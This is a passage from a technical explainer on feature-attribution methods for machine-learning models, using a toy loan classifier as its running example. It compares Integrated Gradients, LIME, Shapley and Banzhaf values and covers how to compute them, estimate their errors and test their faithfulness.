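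Integrated Gradients follows a straight line from the reference to the instance, which is one of many possible routes. Shapley values with a fixed reference instead change one feature at a time and average over all the orders, and the results can be very different. Suppose a lender offers the smaller of two amounts, one based on income and one on collateral. In tens of thousands of dollars, the reference applicant qualifies for 0 on both, and the real applicant qualifies for 1 on income and 3 on collateral. Integrated Gradients assigns the whole offer of 1 to income, because income is the limiting amount all along the line. The Shapley value assigns 1/2 to each, because neither amount produces an offer without the other. Sundararajan and colleagues, whose example has the same numbers, consider it somewhat subjective which result to prefer. An applicant who wants a larger offer would learn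 more from Integrated Gradients, because only a higher income would help.

Sundararajan and Najmi connect Shapley values and Integrated Gradients by splitting each feature's change into many small, equal steps and treating each step as a separate feature. If the score is smooth, the sum of the Shapley values for a feature's steps approaches that feature's Integrated Gradients contribution as the steps shrink.

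### A smooth version of the loan classifier

In the loan example each feature is either present or absent, so there are no slopes to take. One way to supply them is to let income (x₁), collateral (x₂) and the guarantor (x₃) take any value from 0 to 1 and define

f = x₁(x₂ + x₃ − x₂x₃)

When every xᵢ is 0 or 1, this formula returns the loan classifier's decisions. For values between 0 and 1, f is the average of v when each feature is known with probability xᵢ, independently of the others. With all three at 1/2, for example, income is known half the time and at least one of the other two is known three-quarters of the time, so f is 1/2 × 3/4 = 3/8. Guillermo Owen's *Multilinear Extensions of Games* (1972) introduced this construction for games in general. "Multilinear" means that f changes at a constant rate when one xᵢ varies and the others stay fixed.

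The slopes are

- x₂ + x₃ − x₂x₃ for income,
- x₁(1 − x₃) for collateral,
- x₁(1 − x₂) for the guarantor.

Evaluating them at different points produces three familiar sets of contributions:

| Location of the slopes | Income | Collateral | Guarantor | Equivalent method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The applicant (1, 1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | Hiding one feature at a time |
| The midpoint (1/2, 1/2, 1/2) | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | Banzhaf value |
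| Average over the diagonal from (0, 0, 0) to (1, 1, 1) | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | Shapley value |

The slope for a feature is its expected marginal contribution when the other features are known with the given probabilities. The others are known for certain at the applicant's own position, and each is known with probability 1/2 at the midpoint, as in the Banzhaf value. At a point (t, t, t) on the diagonal, the slope is 2t − t² for income and t − t² for each of the others. Averaging over t from 0 to 1 gives 1 − 1/3 = 2/3 for income and 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6 for each of the others.

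The diagonal path gives the Shapley value for any number of features. Suppose each feature arrives at a random time between 0 and 1. When feature i arrives at time t, each of the others has already arrived with probability t, so the slope with respect to i at (t, t, …, t) is i's expected marginal contribution. Averaging this slope over i's arrival time is therefore the same as averaging i's marginal contribution over random orders of arrival.

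Integrated Gradients follows this diagonal, so it returns the Shapley values for this f. It might not do so for a different surface. For example, x₁²(x₂ + x₃ − x₂x₃) gives the same eight decisions, but Integrated Gradients assigns 5/6 to income and 1/12 to each of the others. The Shapley values remain 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6 because they depend only on the values at the eight corners.

A trained network's output can vary in any way between the corners. If the features are binary, no real applicant lies there, since none has a value of 0.4 for "has a guarantor", and the network's output at such points may be an accident of training. For images, the points between the corners can be more realistic than the corners themselves. Sundararajan and Najmi point out that the straight line from a black image passes through versions of the same picture at different brightness, while the subset method replaces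 some of the picture's pixels with black, which makes it look much less like anything in the training data.

### LIME: fitting a line to altered copies

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations". The simple model it fits is called a local surrogate. The usual version works as follows:

1. Describe the instance by features that people can understand, such as the presence of each word in a text or of each patch of similar pixels in an image. The classifier itself may use quite different inputs.
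2. Make many altered copies by switching off random sets of these features, for example by deleting words or greying out patches.
3. Record the classifier's score for each copy.
4. Give each copy a weight of exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the instance and σ is the kernel width. With a small σ, only close copies count.
5. Choose up to K features with the lasso, which sets weak coefficients to zero, and fit a linear model to the scores by weighted least squares.

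The coefficients of the linear model are the contributions. The limit K keeps the explanation short but can leave out alternatives. With K = 1, LIME's explanation of the loan would include income but not collateral or the guarantor.

Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge two other limits. Switching image patches on and off cannot explain why a classifier labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", and no linear model will describe the score well if it is highly nonlinear even close to the instance. The film review with the phrase "not a bad movie" is an example of the second limit. Patel and colleagues report that LIME gave both "not" and "bad" strongly negative contributions, although deleting either word would have changed the classifier's prediction from positive to negative.

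### What the kernel width does

The loan example shows how the width affects the result. In LIME's software for tables, each feature that differs from the instance multiplies a copy's weight by a fixed factor q, which is smaller for a narrower kernel. Suppose the copies are random subsets of the applicant's three features. Multiplying by q for each missing feature then has the same effect as drawing subsets in which each feature is known with probability p = 1/(1 + q). Since the features are independent in these subsets, each coefficient is the average score with the feature minus the average score without it. That is the slope of the smooth loan formula at the point (p, p, p):

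| Factor q | Probability p | Income | Collateral | Guarantor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (very wide kernel) | 1/2 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1/3 | 3/4 | 0.94 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 1/9 | 9/10 | 0.99 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Near 0 (very narrow kernel) | Near 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A very wide kernel therefore gives the Banzhaf values, and a very narrow one gives the result of hiding one feature at a time. Narrowing the kernel makes the explanation more local to this applicant, but LIME then gives less credit to two features that can replace each other.

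LIME's image software measures distance differently, so the intermediate rows would change, but the Banzhaf limit remains. Garreau and Mardaoui (2021) proved in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?* that with a very wide kernel and many samples, a patch's coefficient is twice the difference between the average score with the patch switched on and the overall average. Each patch is on in half of the copies, so this equals the average score with the patch minus the average without it, which is the Banzhaf value, although they do not use the name. They also tested LIME on a detector that returns 1 only if every pixel of a certain shape is lit. When the shape extended over p patches, each patch received about 1/2^(p − 1), which matches the Banzhaf value.

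Changing the width can also reduce the coefficient of a feature that the model uses heavily to 0. In *Explaining the Explainer*, Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) applied LIME to the score 10x₁ − 10x₂, with eight other features that had no effect. At a width of 1, the coefficients were about 11.4 for x₁, −4.1 for x₂ and 0 for the rest. At a width of 0.53, the coefficient for x₂ was also 0. They used a simplified version of LIME that measures distance from the instance's exact values, but they later found that coefficients can also become 0 in the standard software.

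### Bins and random samples

The cancellation comes from the way LIME handles numerical features. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) describe the standard procedure in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*. The software divides each numerical feature into four bins that hold equal shares of the data. To make an altered copy of the instance, it picks a bin at random for each feature and draws a value from that bin. The linear model's inputs record only whether each value falls in the same bin as the instance's value. A coefficient therefore compares scores inside the instance's bin with scores in all the other bins, both higher and lower. In the example with x₂, the weighted average of x₂ happened to be the same inside the bin as outside it.

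Two instances in the same bins also get the same explanation, apart from sampling noise. Suppose a lender approves anyone with an income above $60,000, and one of the bins runs from $50,000 to $80,000. If two-thirds of the values drawn from this bin exceed $60,000, the average score is 2/3 inside the bin and 1/3 outside it, because the two lower bins score 0 and the higher one scores 1. Income's coefficient is then +1/3 both for an applicant with $75,000, who gets the loan, and for an applicant with $55,000, who is rejected because of their income. An applicant just across a bin boundary could get a very different explanation.

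Garreau and von Luxburg also show that if the model is linear, the standard software's coefficients are proportional to the model's own, and features that a model does not use get a coefficient of 0 once the sample is large enough. However, the software draws each feature separately, so its copies can combine values that never occur together, as in the marginal approach.

Random sampling is another source of variation, since two runs on the same instance use different copies. Ribeiro and colleagues described LIME as "fairly robust to sampling noise", but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) identifies sampling as a source of uncertainty that users should not overlook. The problem is worst with many features and a narrow kernel. If a text has 20 words and a coin toss decides whether to keep each one, only 211 of the 1,048,576 possible copies are missing at most two words. A run with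 5,000 samples would contain about one of them, so a kernel that counts only such close copies would base the explanation on almost no data.

*GLIME* (2023) proves that LIME's coefficients stabilize with a sample size that grows exponentially with the number of features and becomes very large for narrow kernels, though a smaller sample may be enough. Garreau and Mardaoui's bound for images grows only as the seventh power of the number of patches, but at the software's default kernel width of 0.25 it includes a factor of about 6 × 10²⁷. Both bounds are too large to follow in practice, and neither measures how unstable LIME is on a typical prediction.

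A more practical check is to run LIME several times and look at the spread of the results, as Garreau and von Luxburg do with 100 runs in many of their experiments. Taking more samples reduces the spread but cannot correct a poor choice of width or bins. Researchers have developed many variants of LIME to suit particular kinds of data or address weaknesses. *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025) covers versions for graphs, survival models and time series, among others.

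### Shapley and Banzhaf values as fitted lines

The link between Banzhaf values and linear models does not need random sampling. Take all eight subsets of the loan features and fit

g(S) = b₀ + the sum of bᵢ over the features i in S

to v(S) by ordinary least squares, with equal weights. Liu, Witter and colleagues (2024), in *Kernel Banzhaf*, prove that such a fit returns the Banzhaf values for any v. Each feature is present in exactly half of the subsets, and the other features are evenly balanced across the two halves. The coefficients therefore do not affect one another, and bᵢ is the average of v over the sets with i minus the average over the sets without it. For income these averages are 3/4 and 0. For collateral they are 1/2 and 1/4.

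The fitted model also shows how much of v the contributions leave out. With b₀ = −1/4, it predicts −1/4 for the empty set instead of 0, and 1/2 for income alone instead of 0. It accounts for 73% of the variation in v, and the other 27% comes from interactions, which no set of three contributions could reproduce.

Shapley values require two changes. The line must pass exactly through both endpoints, so that g is 0 for the empty set and equals v for the full set. Every other subset of size s gets the weight

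(n − 1) / [C(n, s) × s × (n − s)]

where C(n, s) is the number of subsets of that size. This formula is called the Shapley kernel. The link between Shapley values and least squares goes back to work by Charnes and others in 1988, and Lundberg and Lee applied it to classifiers in 2017.

With three features the kernel gives all six intermediate subsets the same weight, 1/3, so the whole difference from the Banzhaf fit comes from the endpoints. They require b₀ = 0 and contributions that sum to 1. By symmetry, collateral and the guarantor each get some amount c, which leaves 1 − 2c for income. The errors are then:

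| Subset | v | g | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0 | 1 − 2c | (1 − 2c)² |
| Collateral | 0 | c | c² |
| Guarantor | 0 | c | c² |
| Income, collateral | 1 | 1 − c | c² |
| Income, guarantor | 1 | 1 − c | c² |
| Collateral, guarantor | 0 | 2c | 4c² |

They sum to 1 − 4c + 12c², which is smallest at c = 1/6. Income gets 2/3.

With more features, the kernel favours very small and very large subsets. If there are five, a subset with one or four features weighs three times as much as one with two or three. This differs from LIME's idea of closeness, because a copy that keeps only one of the instance's features counts as much as a copy that lacks only one. A fit with the Shapley kernel is therefore local only in the sense that every copy mixes the same instance with the same reference. (Kernel SHAP and Kernel Banzhaf estimate the two fits from a sample of subsets.)

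### What the connections settle

These results explain why the methods can give different contributions for the same applicant without any of them being wrong. Once v is fixed, four methods average the same marginal contributions with different weights: hiding one feature at a time, the Banzhaf value, the Shapley value, and a LIME fit with the simple weights used above. Disagreement among them is a sign of interactions, since the weights make no difference when a model is a sum of its features' separate effects. Agreement is weaker evidence that there are no interactions, since Shapley and Banzhaf values always coincide when there are only two features, even if those features interact.

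The connections do not show which weights suit a particular question, and they take v as given. Sarpong and Commey trace the differences among methods to five choices: the value function, the reference, the path, the distribution of altered inputs, and the rule that some methods use to pass a score back through a network. Software often sets these by default. LIME's image software, for example, normally switches off a patch by filling it with its average colour. Garreau and Mardaoui note that an important patch could then get a coefficient near 0 because the fill hardly changes it. This could happen if a classifier recognised aeroplanes by the blue sky around them, since LIME would replace the sky with a similar blue.

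Integrated Gradients is a reasonable choice for a neural network with continuous inputs if a reference input clearly represents the absence of a signal. Tree models and yes-or-no features call for a subset method. LIME is useful when readers need a short explanation based on words or image patches, but anyone who reports a LIME explanation should include the kernel width, the method of switching features off, and how much the coefficients varied between runs.

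## Computing the contributions

The loan classifier has three features and eight subsets, few enough to work through by hand. With n features there are 2^n subsets, and an exact calculation for an arbitrary classifier needs v(S) for every subset S. This is because each v(S) has a non-zero weight in both the Shapley and the Banzhaf formula, and a missing value can't be inferred from the others without some knowledge of the classifier's structure. Thirty features have about a billion subsets. Evaluating them at a millisecond each would take 12 days, or more than three years if v averages over 100 reference cases.

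Some models have a structure that gives exact answers much sooner. For the others, people usually estimate the contributions from a sample of subsets.

### Which models allow a fast exact answer

Computer scientists usually call a calculation tractable if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem (polynomial time). Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues (2025), in *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values*, mapped out where Shapley contributions are tractable. The answer depends on the value function as well as the model:

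| Model | Fixed reference or marginal choice | Conditional choice |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression, decision trees, ensembles that add up their trees' scores | Polynomial | Polynomial for independent features, hard for the distribution in a data set |
| Ensembles whose trees vote on a class | Hard | Hard |
| Neural networks | Hard | Hard |

"Hard" here means at least as hard as a large family of problems for which nobody knows a polynomial algorithm. The difference between the two kinds of tree ensemble comes from additivity. If an ensemble adds up its trees' scores, a program can handle the trees one at a time. A vote compares the total with a threshold, so the contributions to the outcome are no longer sums over trees. Anyone who can choose should therefore explain the ensemble's total score rather than its final label.

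In its survey of related work, *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) lists other models with exact algorithms, including Gaussian processes and some graph neural networks. Hardness results describe the worst case, so contributions may still be feasible to compute exactly for a particular neural network.

### Sampling random orders

Štrumbelj and Kononenko made their 2010 method practical by sampling. Their contributions average over both orders of the features and possible inputs, so they draw from both at once. To estimate the contribution of feature i:

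1. Draw a random order of the features.
2. Draw a random input y. (With a fixed reference, y is always the reference.)
3. Build two inputs. Both take the instance's values for the features that come before i in the order and y's values for those that come after. The first also takes the instance's value for i, and the second takes y's.
4. Score both inputs and record the first score minus the second.
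5. Repeat m times and average the differences.

The average is unbiased, meaning that it is neither too high nor too low on average over many runs. For large m its errors follow a normal distribution, so the number of samples needed to keep the error below e is

m = Z²σ²/e²

where σ² is the variance of the recorded differences and Z depends on the confidence level (2.576 for 99%). Halving the error takes four times as many samples. Since scores lie between 0 and 1, each difference lies between −1 and 1, and σ² cannot exceed 1. In this worst case an error of 0.01 at 99% confidence takes about 65,000 samples per feature, however many features there are.

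Most cases need fewer samples. In the loan example, income adds 1 in two-thirds of the orders and 0 in the rest, so the variance is 2/9 and about 14,700 samples are required. That is far more than necessary for a problem with only six orders, but a classifier with 50 features and the same variance would require the same number.

Štrumbelj and Kononenko tested the algorithm on an ordinary laptop with 23 data sets and eight types of classifier, including naive Bayes, a neural network and boosted ensembles. They could also compute the exact contributions for the eight artificial data sets. About 1,000 samples per feature gave a reasonably low error, and above 10,000 all the estimates were very close to the exact values. The number of samples needed depended on how much a model had learned, whether or not what it had learned was correct. Naive Bayes needed few samples on a problem where it did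 no better than guessing, while a neural network that had overfitted random labels needed many.

No feature in any of the tests had a variance above 0.44, less than half the theoretical maximum. The explanation that needed the most samples was for a neural network trained to recognise whether exactly two of six features had the value 1. The formula gives a total of about 107,000 samples if each feature gets only as many as it needs, compared with about 400,000 in the worst case. Estimating each variance during the run and stopping when the error is small enough would be an improvement, which the 2010 paper left to later work.

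Explanations for the smaller data sets were almost instant, and most of the larger ones took less than a minute. The exception was a heart arrhythmia data set with 279 features, where explaining one prediction of a boosted naive Bayes model took more than an hour. Štrumbelj and Kononenko conclude that the method is less suitable for models with several hundred features. Judging by their figures, the delay was probably due more to slow predictions than to the number of samples, because the variances for this data set were tiny and would require only about 19,000 samples in total.

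### Reusing evaluations

The 2010 algorithm scores two inputs to compute one marginal contribution of one feature. A more efficient variant adds all n features one at a time in a single random order, which yields one marginal contribution for every feature from n + 1 scores. The SHAP software includes a version of this variant called Permutation SHAP.

For Banzhaf values, maximum sample reuse goes further by using every evaluation of v for every feature. It draws random subsets and, for each feature, subtracts the average of v over the subsets without it from the average over those with it. The estimates can be noisy. In the scorecard that gives 100 points for a stable income and 1 for a guarantor, the guarantor's marginal contribution is always 1, so a single before-and-after comparison measures it exactly. With 100 random subsets, maximum sample reuse would typically miss by about 10 points,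 because the subsets with the guarantor and those without would include income at slightly different rates.

Regression still reuses the samples and removes most of this noise. Both values are coefficients of a linear model fitted to v over all subsets, so fitting the same model to a sample of subsets estimates them. For the scorecard, a few subsets are enough to recover 100 and 1 exactly. For Shapley values, Kernel SHAP samples subsets according to the Shapley kernel, evaluates v on each, and fits a linear model constrained to match v on the empty and full subsets.

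Liu and colleagues developed the counterpart for Banzhaf values, Kernel Banzhaf:

1. Draw a subset at random, with every subset equally likely, and add its complement, the set of all the features it leaves out.
2. Describe each subset by a row of numbers, +1/2 for each feature in it and −1/2 for each feature outside it.
3. Evaluate v for each subset.
4. Repeat until the budget runs out, then fit v to the rows by least squares. The coefficients are the estimated Banzhaf values.

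Adding the complement is called paired sampling, and Kernel SHAP can use it too. In Kernel Banzhaf, the two rows of a pair are exact opposites, so the pair affects the fit only through the difference between its two scores. Pairing made the estimates more accurate in Liu and colleagues' experiments, although their theoretical guarantee is almost the same without it.

They compared three estimators on eight data sets, each with a budget of 20 evaluations of v per feature. They used tree models for this comparison, because exact Banzhaf values are available for those. The error is the sum of the squared errors divided by the sum of the squared true values, and these are medians over 50 runs:

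| Data | Features | Kernel Banzhaf | Monte Carlo | Maximum sample reuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 8 | 0.0006 | 0.0173 | 0.0368 |
| German Credit | 20 | 0.0009 | 0.0158 | 0.0511 |
| Communities and Crime | 101 | 0.0008 | 0.0123 | 0.0547 |
| Android malware | 241 | 0.0012 | 0.0155 | 0.0553 |

"Monte Carlo" here means sampling each feature's marginal contributions separately. On German Credit, which has more than a million feature subsets, each method had a limit of 400 evaluations. The typical error, after taking square roots, was about 3% of the size of the contributions for Kernel Banzhaf, 13% for Monte Carlo and 23% for maximum sample reuse.

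Kernel Banzhaf's guarantee requires a number of evaluations that grows only slightly faster than the number of features. The error bound depends on how far v is from a plain sum, so a model with strong interactions needs more evaluations for the same accuracy.

### Correcting an imperfect fit

A linear fit leaves the interactions unexplained, and with a small sample they become noise in the coefficients. Witter, Liu and Musco (2025), in *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values*, fit a more flexible model f to the sampled values of v, then correct for what f gets wrong. By additivity,

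contributions under v = contributions under f + contributions under v − f

If f is a collection of decision trees, the first term on the right can be computed exactly. Maximum sample reuse estimates the second term, with little noise if f fits well. To keep the estimate unbiased, the method divides the sample into ten parts and corrects each part using a model trained on the other nine.

With 40 evaluations per feature, the tree version's average error over eight data sets was 11 times lower than Permutation SHAP's, 6.5 times lower than Kernel SHAP's, and 3.4 times lower than that of Leverage SHAP, a refinement of Kernel SHAP that chooses subsets by their influence on the fit. With very few evaluations, however, the trees have too little data to learn from, and the method does worse than Kernel SHAP. The comparison also favoured the tree version on data sets with 30 or more features, because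 Witter and colleagues needed a model whose exact contributions could be computed and chose a random forest, which is unusually easy for other trees to imitate.

### Exact contributions for trees

A decision tree's score for an input is the score of the leaf the input reaches, so v is a sum with one term per leaf. Each term depends only on the features on the path to that leaf, so the contributions can be computed by summing over leaves instead of over subsets of features.

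The loan classifier can be written as a tree that checks income, then collateral, then the guarantor if there is no collateral. Two leaves approve the loan. With the usual reference applicant, a mixed input reaches the first if income and collateral are both known. It reaches the second if income and the guarantor are known but collateral is not. The Shapley contributions are:

| Approving leaf | Income | Collateral | Guarantor |
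|---|---|---|---|
| Income, collateral | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Income, no collateral, guarantor | 1/6 | −1/3 | 1/6 |
| Sum | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |

Suppose a mixed input reaches a leaf only if *a* particular features are known and *b* others are unknown. For Shapley values, each of the *a* features gets (*a* − 1)! *b*!/(*a* + *b*)! times the leaf's score, and each of the *b* features gets −*a*! (*b* − 1)!/(*a* + *b*)! times the score. For Banzhaf values, both fractions become 1/2^(*a* + *b* − 1), with the same signs. For one reference input, the calculation takes time proportional to *TL* for an ensemble of *T* trees with up to *L* leaves each. For the marginal choice, the program repeats the calculation for each reference input and averages the results.

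TreeSHAP's path-dependent option needs no reference cases. Where a feature is unknown, it follows both branches and weights them by the share of training cases that took each one. For every leaf, the algorithm keeps a running total for each possible number of known features, because the Shapley weights depend on that number. Karczmarz and colleagues found a faster way to combine these totals, and a faster algorithm still for Banzhaf values, which weight every subset equally. With D for the depth of the trees, the costs of explaining one prediction grow as follows:

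| Algorithm | Growth in cost | 1,000 trees, 500 leaves each, depth 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Original TreeSHAP | TLD² | 200 million |
| Improved Shapley algorithm | TLD | 10 million |
| Banzhaf algorithm | TL | 500,000 |

The last column leaves out constant factors, so it shows how the amount of computation scales, not actual running times. In the experiments, computation fell by up to about a factor of ten.

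Later work has removed most of the Banzhaf value's advantage. One faster Shapley method, Linear TreeShap (2022), also has a cost of TLD but accumulates rounding errors. Li, Yu and Low (2026), in *TreeGrad-Ranker*, measured errors up to 10¹⁵ times larger than those of their own algorithm, which uses the slopes of the smooth version of v described in the previous section. For a tree, the slope along the diagonal is a polynomial in t, and a numerical rule called Gauss-Legendre quadrature finds its average, the Shapley value, exactly from a few well-chosen points. For income in the loan example, the slope is 2t − t² and two points are enough:

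- at t = 0.211, the slope is 0.378;
- at t = 0.789, the slope is 0.955;
- their average is 0.667, the Shapley value of 2/3.

Deeper trees need more points in theory. Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu (2026), in *Quadrature-TreeSHAP*, found that eight were enough in practice to match the precision of the software's output, even for very deep trees. The running time then grows as TL, as it does for Banzhaf values, but with a larger constant factor. On 12 benchmark models, their program ran between 1.06 and 10.59 times as fast as TreeSHAP on a CPU. It also stayed accurate on trees more than 32 levels deep, where TreeSHAP's contributions no longer added up correctly. The developers of XGBoost, a widely used library for tree ensembles, have merged the CPU version into their code.

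Karczmarz and colleagues gave three reasons for preferring Banzhaf values on trees, and two of them, speed and rounding, now carry much less weight. The choice can therefore depend on what the contributions are for. The new algorithm doesn't fix a separate weakness of the path-dependent option, which can give different contributions for two trees that compute the same function.

### Guaranteed bounds for neural networks

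Sampling only approximates feature contributions for a neural network, and until recently the only exact method for a general network was to go through every subset of features. In *Verified SHAP*, Boetius, Bassan and colleagues (2026) instead calculate lower and upper bounds on each contribution and narrow the gap between them step by step. Their program, VeriSHAP, uses a technique from software that proves safety properties of neural networks. Given a range for each input, the technique works through the network layer by layer to find bounds on the output.

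The loan example shows the procedure for income:

1. At first, all that is certain is that income adds between 0 and 1 to any set. Its contribution lies between 0 and 1.
2. Split the sets by whether they contain collateral. Each half has a total Shapley weight of 1/2. Income always adds 1 to sets with collateral, and between 0 and 1 to the others. Its contribution lies between 1/2 and 1.
3. Split the sets without collateral by whether they contain the guarantor. Income adds 1 to the one that does, which has a weight of 1/6, and 0 to the empty set. The contribution is 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3.

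The second step handled two sets at once because income added the same amount to both. In a large network, one such step can cover an enormous number of subsets. Boetius and colleagues divided an image of a handwritten digit into 64 patches, which have more than 10¹⁹ subsets, and computed exact contributions in 34 seconds. This was possible because the network's score was constant over large groups of subsets.

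Tabular data was harder. Plain enumeration was faster than VeriSHAP for up to 2²⁰ subsets but ran out of memory beyond that, while VeriSHAP produced exact values for up to 2²⁵. For one data set with 60 features, VeriSHAP took 13 seconds to find every contribution to within 10% of the network's output. It found no useful limits for three other data sets with fewer than 60 features, so the number of features is a poor guide to whether it will work.

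The exact values also allow tests of the estimators on larger neural networks than before. Leverage SHAP was again more accurate than Kernel SHAP. The tree version of regression-adjusted Monte Carlo did well on some data sets and badly on others, which suggests that its earlier results were partly due to random forests being easy to imitate.

### Inputs with thousands of features

Computing time for tree ensembles depends on the number of leaves and the depth of the trees, so thousands of features are not an obstacle by themselves. *QuadraSHAP* (2026) reports tests on text classifiers with up to 181,000 leaves and trees up to 100 levels deep. Its algorithm was two to four times as fast as Linear TreeShap and 15 to 30 times as fast as the standard SHAP program.

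Contributions are harder to compute for other models. For a document of 5,000 words, even 20 evaluations per word means running the model 100,000 times. ProxySPEX (2025) fits boosted trees to a small sample of v and keeps only the strongest patterns in them. According to Witter and colleagues, it is more accurate than Kernel SHAP with up to five evaluations per feature, but less accurate with a moderate or large number. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (2026) also fits trees to v, but uses a fast formula to compute the interactions directly from the leaves. The formula is exact for the fitted trees, but does not correct any error in fitting them to v.

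Explaining paragraphs or image patches instead of words or pixels requires less computation, but merging features can change their Shapley total, as it did for collateral and the guarantor. Estimates at this scale are also difficult to check, because exact values are available only for special kinds of model.

### Reporting the error

Each estimated contribution should be reported with its margin of error and the number of evaluations used to compute it. With 1,000 random orders for each feature, the 99% margins in the loan example are about 0.04 for income and 0.03 for collateral and the guarantor. A run might well give collateral 0.18 and the guarantor 0.15, although their true values are equal. With many features, some estimates will differ from the true values by more than their margins by chance. With 279 features and 99% margins, we should expect about three such estimates.

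Permutation sampling provides these margins with almost no extra computation, from the spread of the recorded differences. A single run of Kernel SHAP doesn't provide them, so one has to repeat it and see how much the results vary. Checking that the contributions add up to the right total doesn't help estimate the error, because both methods guarantee that total even after a very short run. Kernel SHAP enforces it as a constraint, and permutation sampling reaches it whenever it adds all the features in one order.

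Even exact contributions can be uncertain if the model is based on few cases. Zhu and colleagues use a method that adds imaginary cases to a decision tree's leaves. In their example, a tree classified a patient as not diabetic, with contributions of −0.137 from blood glucose and −0.130 from body mass index. With two imaginary cases, the sizes of these contributions could range from 0.133 to 0.141 and from 0.122 to 0.135, respectively. The ranges overlap, so it is unclear which feature mattered more, but both contributions remained much larger than that of age, which reached at most 0.073. Using more samples to compute the contributions would not narrow these ranges, since they come from the training data.

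Sampling also cannot settle the choice of v. For the loan applicants described earlier, income's contribution was 5/12 under the marginal choice and 1/4 under the conditional one. With enough samples, the margin of error around each number would be too narrow to include the other. Reference cases involve both sampling error and the choice of v. If a program draws 100 past applicants to represent all of them, a different 100 would give slightly different contributions, and repeating the draw measures that error. Deciding whether past applicants are the right comparison is part of choosing v. When two choices of v are both defensible, it is better to report two sets of contributions, each with its own margin of error, than to average them or merge them into one wide range.

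## Testing whether contributions reflect the model

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what the model computes. It differs from numerical accuracy, since a program can compute Shapley values to ten decimal places and still describe the classifier poorly. It also differs from plausibility. If a classifier rejects loan applicants because of their postcode, a faithful explanation ranks postcode first, even if a loan officer finds that hard to believe.

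In most real applications, contributions cannbe checked against the correct ones, because the true importance of each feature is unavailable (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022, *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*). Knowing the model is not always enough either. The loan classifier's whole rule is known, yet it supports at least three sets of contributions for income, collateral and the guarantor: 1, 0, 0 from hiding one feature at a time; 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 from Shapley; and 3/4, 1/4, 1/4 from Banzhaf. Researchers therefore test for consequences that should follow if an explanation is faithful.

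### Deleting features in order

The most common test is to delete features one at a time, from the largest contribution to the smallest, and record the score after each deletion. A steep early fall supports the explanation. An insertion test starts from the reference and adds the instance's values in the same order, so an early rise supports the explanation. Researchers usually summarise each curve by the area under it, which should be small for deletion and large for insertion.

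For the loan applicant, deletion means replacing a value with the reference applicant's:

| Order of deletion | Start | After one | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, collateral, guarantor | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Collateral, income, guarantor | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Collateral, guarantor, income | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Shapley values rank income first and get the best possible curve, but so does every other explanation that ranks income first, even one that gives the guarantor a contribution of −1/2. Once income is deleted, the score is 0 and further deletions provide no information. The test also cannot distinguish between the last two orders, although one ranks income second and the other ranks it last.

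Redundancy causes a worse error when a tester checks features one at a time. Deleting collateral leaves the score at 1, so its Shapley contribution of 1/6 looks like a mistake, and the guarantor's contribution fails the same check. But deleting both features lowers the score to 0, and the applicant loses the loan. No set of contributions can predict all three results, because the first two require each feature's contribution to be 0 and the third requires the two contributions to sum to 1. The problem comes from describing two substitutes with one number each, but a tester who sees only the failed check could easily blame the explanation method.

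Deletion also needs replacement values, so its results depend on the choice of reference. If the altered input is unlike anything in the training data, the score may fall for that reason alone.

### Retraining the model and scrambling its weights

In 2018, Hooker and colleagues proposed Remove and Retrain, which avoids testing a model on inputs unlike its training data. It removes the top-ranked features from every case, trains a new model on what is left and measures the loss of accuracy. On large image data sets, many popular methods identified important pixels no better than random selection.

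With retraining, however, the test measures how much information the remaining features hold about the outcome. Suppose, as before, that half of the loan applicants have both a stable income and collateral and the other half have neither. A new classifier trained without the income column can use collateral instead and reproduce every decision. Income then looks unimportant because accuracy does not drop, even though the original classifier would reject anyone whose income entry was deleted. The test is also impossible for people who cannot retrain the model, as Krishna and colleagues note.

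Another test keeps the data fixed and randomizes the model. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained image network's weights with random numbers and recomputed the explanations. If the explanation of a bird photograph still outlines the bird, the outline must come from the photograph, since the randomized network has learned nothing about birds. Some widely used methods failed in this way. Passing is only weak evidence that a method's contributions reflect the model, though. A method that reversed the sign of every Shapley value would pass easily, because its output would change with the weights.

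### Models built with known rules

Researchers can also test a method on a model built so that the correct contributions are known. The simplest case is a linear model with known coefficients. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, propose as a minimum standard that a method which explains models by fitting a linear one should recover a model that is already linear. A method that fails this test has little to recommend it, but passing does not show whether the method handles interactions, which cause most of the difficulty.

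Planted rules have another weakness when a model has to learn them from data, because it may learn something else that fits equally well. In *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, for example, Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to make short-term forecasts of the Lorenz-63 system, three equations that produce chaotic motion. The network's typical error was 0.67%. They derived reference answers from the equations for several families of explanation, some measuring the response to small changes and others dividing up the output.

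The families measure different things, so no single reference could be used to judge them all. The network's explanations also sometimes differed most from the physical references where its forecasts were best. These explanations may still be faithful to the network, because the references describe the physical system. Software can compute a network's slopes exactly, so a wrong slope suggests that the network predicts well without having learned the right local behaviour. A benchmark built from a planted rule can therefore penalise a method for accurately showing the model's own error.

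These limitations help explain why the evidence does not favour one method. Sarpong and Commey report that evaluations on the same benchmarks have produced incompatible conclusions about which method is most faithful.

### How often methods disagree

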